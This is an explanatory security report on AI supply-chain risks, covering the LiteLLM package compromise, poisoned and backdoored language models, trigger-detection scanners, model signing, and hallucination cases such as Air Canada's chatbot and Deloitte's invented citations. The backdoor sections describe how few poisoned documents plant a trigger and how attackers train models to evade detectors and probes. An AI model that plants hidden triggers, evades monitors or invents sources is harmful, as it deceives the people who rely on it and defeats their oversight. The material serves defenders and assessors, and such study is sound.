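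The assessor next compares the published package with its source by downloading it from the registry, finding the matching version in the public repository and looking for anything that appears only in the package. This would have exposed both March versions, which had no counterpart in the repository. LiteLLM made the same comparison for its earlier releases, back to 1.78.0. It also calculated each file's hash and searched the file for known signs of the malware.

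The October release would have been harder to check. It came in seven builds for different operating systems, and the malware was compiled into processor instructions that a person can't readily read. To verify compiled code, an assessor has to rebuild it from the source and compare the two versions, which often differ for harmless reasons such as a date stored in the file. The extra startup files would still have stood out. Few companies have the resources to check every dependency this way, so it makes sense to start with packages that run near valuable keys.

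The last exercise is a rehearsal in which the assessors pick a harmless package that the company uses in several places and announce, without warning, that one version of it is malicious. They time how long staff take to find every machine that installed it, block it, rebuild the systems and replace the keys those systems could reach. Build servers often run for only a few minutes, so some of the machines will no longer exist, and staff will need logs to know what was on them. Afterwards the assessors try the old keys to check that they no longer work. Beaumont's test in August was of this kind, and the organisation failed it.

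Sending the model test prompts through an infected gateway would reveal none of this. As researchers describe it, the LiteLLM malware copied files and did not change the model's answers, whereas the wholesaler's tampered package visibly changed the outgoing email. The models ran on the providers' servers, where nobody had tampered with them. In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, Cory Michal, head of security at the software company AppOmni, also distinguishes this attack from prompt injection and other abuse of a model's behaviour.

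The malicious code in version 1.82.8 ran as soon as Python started. If a tester had installed that version to try some prompts, the code would have sent the keys on the tester's machine to the attackers before any prompt reached a model.

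## Backdoored models: when the weights cannot be trusted

A company that runs a language model on its own servers has to download the model as well as the packages around it. Public repositories hold millions of models and datasets. A downloaded model can be unsafe in two ways. The file may contain code that runs as soon as a program loads it, much like a malicious package. Or the file may load safely but contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that somebody trained into the weights to appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Microsoft (2026) recommends malware scanning as a first defence against malicious code in model files, but treats backdoors as a separate problem. A backdoor of this kind gives a scanner no malicious code to find, because the model still predicts the next token in the ordinary way, using weights that somebody has adjusted.

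### Files that run code and files that hold numbers

Many older model files use pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. Loading the file runs the instructions, so an attacker only has to add one that starts a program. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* reports that Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026* lists model files of this kind among the weak points in the supply chain.

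A file scanner reads the instructions without running them and looks for calls that a model shouldn't need, such as opening a network connection. An attacker may still find a harmful call that the scanner doesn't look for. A format with no place for instructions is safer. A safetensors file contains a header, which gives the name, shape and position of each table of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, which the loading program only copies into memory. The rest of the download still needs checking, because some models come with their own Python code, and a company that agrees to run it loses the protection of the format.

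Neither the safetensors format nor a scanner protects against a backdoor. Suppose an attacker trains a model to give a thief's account number whenever a question contains a certain delivery code. The training changes many of the model's weights slightly, say from 0.0132 to 0.0135. Both values are valid, and a safetensors file can store either. A scanner can't detect the change because it has nothing to compare the weights with and no rule for what a weight should be.

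### How many poisoned documents it takes

An attacker can put a backdoor in a model without access to it, through data poisoning. Developers train models on text from the public web, and the attacker adds or alters some of that text so that the model learns what the attacker wants. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on how much poisoned text this takes, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

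They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The standard training set had about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using compute efficiently, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

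A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (a short made-up tag) and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model trained on these documents would write normally until the tag appeared and then produce gibberish.

To measure this, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A text has a perplexity of 50 if the model gives every token a probability of one in 50. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

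Previous researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. At an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, that would be about 7,000 documents for the 600-million-parameter model and about 155,000 for the 13-billion-parameter one. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. In the experiment, the same 250 documents were enough to backdoor both models, although they made up 0.0035% of the smaller model's training text and only 0.00016% of the larger one's. One person could write 250 web pages, and developers who collect more text give an attacker more places to put them. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text.

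The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. This matters more to the wholesaler, which will never train a model from scratch but might fine-tune one on its correspondence. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

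### What gibberish leaves unproved

The researchers chose a backdoor that produces gibberish partly because they could measure its effect during this first stage of training. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can't be tested until the model has learned to refuse, because before then the model will continue a harmful text with or without the trigger.

But gibberish is a crude behaviour, and a thief exploiting the wholesaler's assistant would need a reply that is normal except for the account number. Souly and colleagues also made a model switch from English to German, a more controlled change, and again the number of documents mattered more than their share of the training data. They leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. Anthropic's own account of the work limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

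The team also did not show that a backdoor planted this way reaches a finished product. After the first stage of training, developers run several more to make the model helpful and safe. Souly and colleagues say it is an open question whether backdoors survive realistic versions of these stages, and report in an appendix that their own did not survive a simpler version. An earlier Anthropic study of "sleeper agents" found that backdoors could survive safety training, especially in larger models, but the researchers had planted them after the first stage. Souly and colleagues also put their documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past any filters the developer uses. Pages with plausible but false payment details would be harder to filter out than pages that end in random tokens, which should be fairly easy to catch.

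The experiment is good evidence that size alone doesn't protect a model, at least up to 13 billion weights. It is much weaker evidence of how easily a stranger could plant a profitable backdoor in a model that people use.

### Searching a model for its trigger

Ordinary quality tests are a poor way to find a backdoor, because their questions don't contain the trigger. When Souly and colleagues ran a poisoned model through eight standard benchmarks, no score changed by more than one percentage point. Several groups in 2026 have therefore tried to find the trigger in the model itself.

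*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner by Microsoft researchers that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the training examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and has it continue from there 510 times, with different settings. Some of the output repeats poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner picks out recurring strings and puts each in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the model attend little to the question and produce output that is more predictable and unlike its normal answer. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any changes the model's behaviour enough to raise an alarm.

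This method suits triggers that are fixed phrases, but a trigger can also be a meaning that users express in different words. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. They found only weak signs that this model had memorised its poisoned examples. Their own method trains a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The imitating model never learns the backdoor, so prompts on which the two models still differ sharply deserve a closer look.

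In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume that the tester has no clean model but knows what misbehaviour to look for. They built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion weights. The search that worked best was also the simplest. It adds each of some 24,000 tokens to a set of prompts and checks which one most often produces the misbehaviour. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) instead examines the weights without running the suspect model. He subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned one, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token, and looks for a token that stands out compared with clean fine-tunes of the same original.

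| Method | What the tester needs | Backdoors found | False alarms | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The weights | 36 of 41 with a fixed output; 5 of 6 that produced insecure code | None in 13 clean models | Triggers that vary or depend on context; models that haven't memorised the poison |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | The weights, a clean public model, and prompts close to the trigger | Ranks prompts by suspicion instead of giving a verdict | No single rate | Triggers unlike anything in the test prompts |
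| Hughes and colleagues | The weights and the suspected misbehaviour | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests | In one model, 97% of random tokens had the same effect | Triggers that aren't on the list of tokens |
| Khilar | The weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tunes | 14 of 14 in two small models | None in 6 clean models, after an adjustment | Attackers who train against the method |

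These figures somewhat overstate how well the methods work. *ToxScreen* included the planted trigger in its list of candidates, but a real tester couldn't be sure it was there. One of its backdoors had no trigger word and made the model write negatively about a named person whenever that person came up. Thirteen clean models is also a very small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none of the thirteen, and a repository that used it on a million models would have some 100,000 false alarms to investigate.

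Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, but this is true only of the search for candidates. In the final step, they used one score for fixed outputs and another, from a program that checks code for vulnerabilities, for insecure code. A model that changed only the account number in an otherwise normal reply would probably need its own score, which somebody would have to think of. Even with the right score, the scanner missed five of the 41 fixed-output backdoors because it failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or left it out of the final ten.

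Attackers can also adapt to detection methods. Khilar tested his own method by penalising models during training for leaving the trace it detects. The method then failed on all eight models, and their backdoors worked as well as before. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a comparable attack on their own method and found that it couldn't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. That result is encouraging, but it comes from a single attack that they designed themselves.

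The stage of training at which a backdoor is planted may also matter. Most of these experiments used backdoors planted during fine-tuning. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines models whose makers had planted harmless language-switching triggers during the first stage of training. The parts of the models that responded to the triggers overlapped substantially with those that normally control the output language. A detector that looks for unusual activity could therefore miss a backdoor that works through parts the model normally uses.

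An alarm from one of these scanners is therefore a good reason to reject a model, or at least to investigate it. A clean result is weak evidence of safety, and Microsoft recommends using its scanner as one component among several. All four methods need the weights, so a customer who reaches a model only through its provider's servers cannot use them.

### A valid signature on a poisoned model

If a company can't tell from the weights whether a model is safe, it can at least find out where they came from. Publishers can sign models as they sign packages. But as with LiteLLM's October release, a valid signature doesn't mean the contents are safe.

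Suppose the wholesaler buys a model from a small vendor, which has fine-tuned an open model on 20,000 examples of invoice correspondence. A contractor supplied some of the examples, including a few hundred in which the answer to a question containing a certain delivery code is the contractor's own account number. The vendor tests the model on questions that happen not to contain the code, then hashes the weights and signs the hash. The wholesaler downloads the files, calculates the same hash and checks the signature against the vendor's public key. The signature is valid and the vendor is genuine, but the model already had a backdoor when the vendor signed the hash.

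A signature protects against changes made after the publisher signs, and the contractor had finished tampering with the model before then. If an attacker had instead swapped the signed files on the download site, the hashes wouldn't have matched, and the wholesaler could have refused the model.

A model's signature also stops matching when someone converts the model to another format, merges it with another model or quantises it (stores each weight less precisely to save memory), because each step produces a new file with a new hash. According to Help Net Security, Cisco warns that tampering can survive these steps and that many repositories offer little cryptographic assurance about a model's origin or history. Whoever makes the new file has to sign it and record which file it came from, or the customer can't trace it back.

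An AI bill of materials can hold that record. For the wholesaler's model, it would list the underlying open model, the datasets and any adapters, with a hash for each, and name the datasets' suppliers. If another of the vendor's customers discovered the contractor's trick, the wholesaler could check whether its own model had used the same data. However, the inventory can include only what the vendor knows, and an entry such as "web text" doesn't identify a supplier to contact.

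The vendor needs more detail than that about its training data. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend signing datasets and tracking their provenance to defend against people who can influence training data. A signature on the contractor's examples would have the same weakness as the one on the weights. A record of who supplied each example would be more useful, because the vendor could have someone else review the contractor's examples, or train a second model without them and compare the two models' answers.

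### Testing again after fine-tuning

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also recommend repeating safety tests whenever someone adapts a model. Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards, and it doesn't reliably remove backdoors. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning itself triggered the backdoor, so a model could pass every test on arrival and misbehave only after the customer had adapted it.

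The wholesaler should therefore test the exact file it will put into use, after all fine-tuning and conversion, and compare the results with those from before these steps. Because it knows what its customers write about and what the right answers are, it can also run a test that a general-purpose scanner can't. Testers can take one payment question and vary a single detail at a time, using real delivery codes, customer names, dates and banks. The account number in the answer should change only when the ledger lists a different one. Testing 500 codes with one question each takes 500 calls to the model and a short program to compare the answers. This will find the contractor's backdoor if the code that triggers it is among the 500.

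A backdoor may go undetected, so limits outside the model matter here as well. Comparing outgoing account numbers with the ledger would block the contractor's number, even if nobody knew the backdoor existed. CaMeL would help less than it does against a hostile email, because its design relies on keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. If that model had a backdoor and a clerk's own request contained the trigger, the plan itself could be malicious. The policies that the interpreter applies to every tool call would then be the only protection left.

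A company can also monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal calculations. In controlled sleeper-agent models, the probes separated normal behaviour from imminent misbehaviour almost perfectly, without any information about the trigger. The paper cautions that this result may not hold for other model families or against an attacker who trains a model to evade a known probe.

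### Poisoning or supply chain

A poisoned model can fall under either of two OWASP entries, "supply chain" or "data and model poisoning". According to Bugcrowd, a security-testing company, the 2025 supply-chain entry covers compromised models, datasets, plugins or dependencies brought into the system, while the poisoning entry covers manipulating training data to change how a model behaves. Invicti says the 2026 poisoning entry also covers the subversion of fine-tuning.

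One entry thus concerns how a bad component arrived and the other how it became bad. Keeping them apart is useful because the attacks call for different defences, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list separate ones for an attacker who can influence training data and an attacker who can tamper with finished files. Signed files and controlled builds work against tampering. An attacker who influences training data may not need access to anyone's systems. They can openly publish a misleading web page, and a developer can collect it as intended, without any failure in the delivery chain.

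An assessor can decide the main label by asking where the tampering happened in relation to the company under assessment.

| What happened | Main label | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| A thief replaces the weights on the vendor's download site | Supply chain | A backdoor, if the new weights contain one |
| A contractor poisons the vendor's data and the wholesaler buys the model | Supply chain | Data poisoning, as the cause |
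| The wholesaler fine-tunes a model on its own mailbox, which includes a stranger's planted emails | Data and model poisoning | The unfiltered mailbox, as the point of entry |
| The assistant retrieves a stranger's email and follows the instruction in it | Prompt injection | The wrong account number, as the result |

For the buyer, a poisoned model from a third party is a supply-chain finding, with poisoning recorded as its cause. It should be one finding with two labels, because two findings would count the same event twice. An assessor working for the vendor would reasonably put poisoning first, since the vendor can review its data and the buyer can't. The recommended fixes for the buyer are instead to replace the model, require the vendor to disclose its data suppliers, and test the next model with the buyer's own delivery codes.

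The last two rows of the table could involve the same email. If the assistant only reads the email, deleting it from the mailbox stops the attack. Once the wholesaler has trained the model on it, deleting it doesn't undo the attack, and the wholesaler has to restore an earlier copy of the weights or retrain without the email.

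## Air Canada's chatbot: a false answer without an attacker

In November 2022, an Air Canada customer lost several hundred dollars by relying on a false answer from the chatbot on the airline's website. The details come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. The case involves no attacker, unlike EchoLeak, the LiteLLM attacks and the backdoored models, where somebody deliberately wrote the text, code or training examples that made a system misbehave.

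### A refund the airline did not offer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, a reduced rate for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot's reply, someone who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's page on the subject, but the policy on that page did not cover requests made after the journey.

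Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee put the reduced fare at about $380 each way (all sums are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply for it. Moffatt bought full-price tickets for $794.98 and $845.38 and applied for the refund on 17 November. Months of emails followed. In February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

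Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page, but it didn't explain why a customer should trust one part of the site over another or check one against the other. It relied on its contract terms too, but didn't give the tribunal a copy.

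Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed Moffatt a duty of care, gave misleading information without taking reasonable care to ensure it was accurate, and caused a loss when Moffatt reasonably relied on that information. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision doesn't establish what kind of software the chatbot used, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it and Rivers didn't need any to decide the case. A language model may have invented the refund rule, or a scripted program may have displayed text written by an employee. Scripted chatbots were still common when Moffatt used this one, almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Only an invented rule would be a hallucination, so the case is better evidence of what a false answer can cost a company than of how models produce false answers.

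### Deloitte's invented references

The software in the second case is not in doubt. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* says that an Australian government department hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 to review a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Storyboard18's *Deloitte’s AI fiasco* says that Deloitte used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to help draft parts of the report, which the department published on 4 July 2025.

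Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, describe three references to non-existent academic works and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment in Deloitte's report. Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, spotted the errors and alerted the media (Fortune, 2025). In October the department replaced the report with a version that omitted more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee.

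Rudge complained, in remarks quoted by NDTV, that Deloitte's corrections replaced each invented reference with five, six or more new ones instead of a single real one. This suggests that the drafters wrote some of the claims first and looked for support later.

The department had commissioned an expert "independent assurance review" from Deloitte and published it without noticing the invented references. A specialist outside both organisations found them about a month after publication.

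### Clean input and genuine software

Moffatt asked an ordinary question about bereavement fares, so a filter for hostile instructions would have found none. A filter strict enough to block the question would have made the chatbot useless. Deloitte's staff were using the model for their own work, and nobody has suggested that an outsider planted text in its input.

Checking the software would not have helped either. If Air Canada had pinned every package to an exact version and verified every signature, the chatbot would still have given customers the same false answer. Deloitte could have confirmed that it was using the real GPT-4o, and the invented references would still have gone into the report.

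Limiting what the systems could do wouldn't have helped either. Air Canada's chatbot needed no access to payments or private files to cause the loss, because Moffatt read the answer and bought the tickets. CaMeL wouldn't have caught the false answer, since it doesn't check whether a reply is true.

### Why a model guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, traces such guesses to both main stages of a model's training.

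In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to imitate an enormous body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this should lead to errors even if everything in the text is true. They compare writing with what seems an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid, where half the statements are valid and half are random errors. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones can hardly write only true ones. They express this as an inequality:

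error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − *V*/*E* − *δ*

*V* is the number of valid statements and *E* the number of possible errors. For birthdays the ratio *V*/*E* is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, *δ*, measures a kind of miscalibration: the mismatch between the probabilities the model gives to statements and how often such statements occur in the text. Pretraining tends to make it small. When both terms are small, a model that misjudges 10% of statements will produce text in which at least about 20% of statements are false.

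A model misjudges some kinds of facts more often than others. It can learn spelling from patterns in other words, but birthdays follow no such pattern, so it has to have seen each one, preferably often. Einstein's appears in many documents, while a stranger's may appear only once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues use an old method from Alan Turing that estimates how much remains unseen from the share of observations that have turned up exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

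The wholesaler's euro account number is an extreme example. It doesn't appear in any training text, and no one could work it out from the company's name. The model was trained on plenty of other account numbers, though, so it can produce one with the right length.

A model could avoid all such errors by always replying "I don't know", but pretraining rewards it for imitating its training text, which that reply would do poorly. Developers could teach the model to admit ignorance in the second stage, post-training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty, just as a student gains by guessing on a multiple-choice exam. Developers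 who compete on these scores therefore have a reason to train models that guess.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be in an answer before giving it, and scoring it accordingly. For a confidence threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

Suppose the model's confidence, meaning its probability of being right, is *p*. It gains 1 point with probability *p* and loses *t*/(1 − *t*) with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected score for answering is

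*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if its expected score is positive. Multiplying by 1 − *t* turns the condition into *p*(1 − *t*) > *t*(1 − *p*), or *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*. The *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*.

With *t* = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with a confidence of 0.6 can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 for answering, so it should decline. Under ordinary marking, where errors cost nothing, it can expect 0.6 and should guess. It should guess even with a confidence of 0.01. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, which doesn't follow from their formula. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds.)

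They consider it impractical for a general benchmark to match the penalty to real harm, because the harm depends on who is using the model and for what. A company testing its own system can at least estimate that harm. Suppose a correct reply about a bank account saves the wholesaler £2 of a clerk's time, while a wrong one misdirects £5,000. An error then costs 2,500 times as much as a correct answer saves, and the threshold is 2,500/2,501, or 99.96%. A model answering from memory can't plausibly meet that standard. For a question about the warehouse's opening hours, where a mistake means a customer has to make a phone call, a threshold of 75% might be enough.

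### How far the explanation goes

The proof about pretraining applies to base models, which customers rarely use directly. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for these models. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The inequality therefore can't predict how often a finished product will invent something, especially one that can search.

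Its treatment of truth is also narrow. *Innovation* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of hallucination, points out that an earlier version of the theory defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, true or not. Kalai and colleagues' newer version separates valid statements from errors, but still assumes that the training text has no errors. They expect the many errors in real text to make models err more. An airline's old refund policy might have been correct when it was written, and a model that repeated it faithfully would mislead a customer without inventing anything.

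The argument about post-training is weaker than the proof because it rests on incentives. Kalai and colleagues didn't train two otherwise identical models under different marking schemes to see whether one guessed less. The scoring rule also works only if a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They reproduce a chart of OpenAI's older GPT-4 in which the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after further training. A model that is 95% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time will keep answering under penalties that should make it abstain.

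Opinions also differ somewhat on where to apply penalties. Kalai and colleagues would add confidence thresholds to mainstream benchmarks, including one in which models repair software. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models, agrees that marking without penalties encourages guessing about facts, but thinks it is useful for models to attempt programming tasks even when they might fail. This seems right where failure is easy to detect. A programmer can run doubtful code to see whether it works, whereas Moffatt had no quick way to test a refund policy.

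### 59% of what?

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test called *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The questions are difficult, have short, exact answers, and come from fields such as law, health, business and software. The model gets no documents or search tools and is told that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. A second model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The original version had 6,000 questions. The current one, introduced in October 2026, has 3,000, because the firm removed those that had become too easy.

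The firm's "hallucination rate" is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The most recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' running table of results, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and, for OpenAI's newest model, from the firm's article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% | November 2026 |
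| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% | October 2026 |

The 59% in the first row covers only the questions that Astra did not answer correctly. On 59% of those, it gave a wrong answer when it could have given a partial one or declined.

Three imaginary models show how much this matters. Each answers 1,000 questions, with no partially correct answers.

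| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | 600 | 900 |
| Incorrect | 60 | 240 | 60 |
| Declined | 540 | 160 | 40 |
| Hallucination rate | 60/600 = 10% | 240/400 = 60% | 60/100 = 60% |

Model B is more accurate than model A but makes four times as many false statements, because it attempts far more questions. Model C has the same hallucination rate as model B but makes a quarter as many false statements. A buyer who looks only at accuracy would prefer B to A, and one who looks only at hallucination rate would see no difference between B and C.

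Whether A or B is better depends on how serious an error is. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that deducts one point for each wrong answer, equivalent to a threshold of 50%. By that score, B beats A by 360 points to 340. At a threshold of 75%, which deducts three points for each error, A scores 220 and B scores −120. The AA-Omniscience instructions call for care but don't specify how much, and Kalai and colleagues warn that without a stated threshold no single model will generally be best.

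The real results contain a similar pair. In the firm's table, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68% of questions correct, but its net score was 46 because it answered about 22 questions in every hundred falsely. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered about 59 questions in every hundred correctly and only about five falsely. Argon's hallucination rate was 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, so it can't have answered as many as half the questions correctly.

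These differences also bear on the argument about incentives. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete on many of the same benchmarks, so the way those benchmarks are scored can't explain why their models differ so much in how often they guess. Developers evidently have a good deal of choice. A year earlier, Google's leading model was the most accurate on the original test and had a rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. The higher rate for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't necessarily a step backwards, because Artificial Analysis had changed the questions in between.

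A model's hallucination rate on one test is a poor guide to its rate on another. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% on its own evaluation, then changed the figure to 2% later the same day, according to Fortune (2026). The same model's rate was 51% on AA-Omniscience, which selects questions that are hard for models. The wholesaler's customers ask easier questions, but about facts no model could have memorised, so neither test's results predict how often its assistant will be wrong.

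### Wrong about the world and wrong about the document

A company's assistant usually answers from documents that a search has added to its prompt, and it can contradict those documents. Kalai and colleagues mention that a hallucination that contradicts the prompt is commonly called "intrinsic", and one that contradicts the training data or the outside world is called "extrinsic". Deloitte's non-existent references were extrinsic. Moffatt's chatbot contradicted the airline's own page, but we can't tell which kind of error it made because nobody knows whether that page was part of its input.

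An answer can match its source and still be wrong, as when the search returns last year's price list and the wholesaler's assistant quotes it accurately. An answer can also be right without any support, as when the assistant finds no document but guesses the correct delivery charge. An assessor who checks only the facts or only the source will miss one of these failures.

To test general knowledge, the tester needs questions with settled answers and a model with no access to documents, as in AA-Omniscience. To test document-based work, the tester supplies the documents and compares the output with them. Artificial Analysis runs a test of this sort, with 120 legal tasks, together with Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. A panel of three judges grades the work against a list of requirements. Work that meets every requirement still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.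 IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives an invented citation as an example, so Deloitte's report would have scored zero under this rule.

Some document tests measure more than hallucination. In GDP.pdf, models answer questions about 100 professional documents and pass a task only if they satisfy every criterion that experts wrote for it. The highest pass rate in September 2026 was 33.2%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A model can fail a task by leaving out a footnote, so a failure does not always mean that the model made a false statement.

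To test the wholesaler's assistant, an assessor can begin with the company's binding documents, such as the ledger, the price list and the returns policy, and write questions about each in customers' own words. Some questions should have no answer in the documents. Others should have a related page that suggests a wrong answer, like the page on sterling payments that led to the invented euro number. The assessor saves the search results with each reply. If the right page is missing from the results, the developers need to repair the search. If the page is there but the reply contradicts it, the fault is in how the model used the page.

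The assessor then breaks each reply into separate claims and marks each one as supported, contradicted or absent from the documents. Marking whole replies is too coarse, because a grader might well have rated the chatbot's reply to Moffatt broadly accurate and helpful despite the one false claim that cost money. The reply correctly said that Air Canada offered reduced fares after a death in the family, and it linked to the right page.

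The assessor also repeats questions to find false answers that recur. A recurring false answer misleads every customer who asks the question, and if it is the name of a software package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register that name. Even if 300 representative questions produce no false answers, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a wholesaler with 2,000 payment questions a year, that would be about 20 wrong replies.

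### What might have caught the errors

Retrieval is the most common remedy, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucinations. It lets the model answer from a retrieved page instead of relying on what it learned in training. It doesn't remove the incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful, and it doesn't help with miscalculation. Retrieval also lets strangers add text to the model's input, so a company that adds a mailbox search to reduce false answers risks prompt injection.

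Air Canada's case shows that linking to a source isn't enough. The chatbot's false answer linked to the page with the correct policy. Many customers will assume that an answer agrees with the page it links to, and few will open the page to check. The company has to check the answer against the page before the customer sees it.

The difficulty of that comparison depends on the claim. Ordinary software can look up a reference in a library catalogue or search a judgment for a quotation, and such a search would have shown that the judge's supposed words weren't there. But a program must interpret both sentences to notice that "you can apply after you travel" conflicts with a policy excluding requests after travel, which in practice means using another language model. That second model can also make mistakes, but its task is narrower than the first's, and a company can measure its error rate on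 pairs of claims and passages that people have already judged.

Even a perfect catalogue search would prove only that a work exists. Deloitte's replacement references could all have been real and still not have supported the sentences that cited them, so a person or a model has to read each cited passage to check.

Abstention works well when staff can easily handle the questions the model declines. If the wholesaler's assistant passes 15% of its 2,000 payment questions to a clerk, the clerk has about one extra question each working day. An airline with millions of passengers would need many more people, and would be tempted to lower the threshold. The decision to decline also shouldn't depend only on the model's confidence. Checking account numbers against the ledger, for example, works regardless of how confident the model is.

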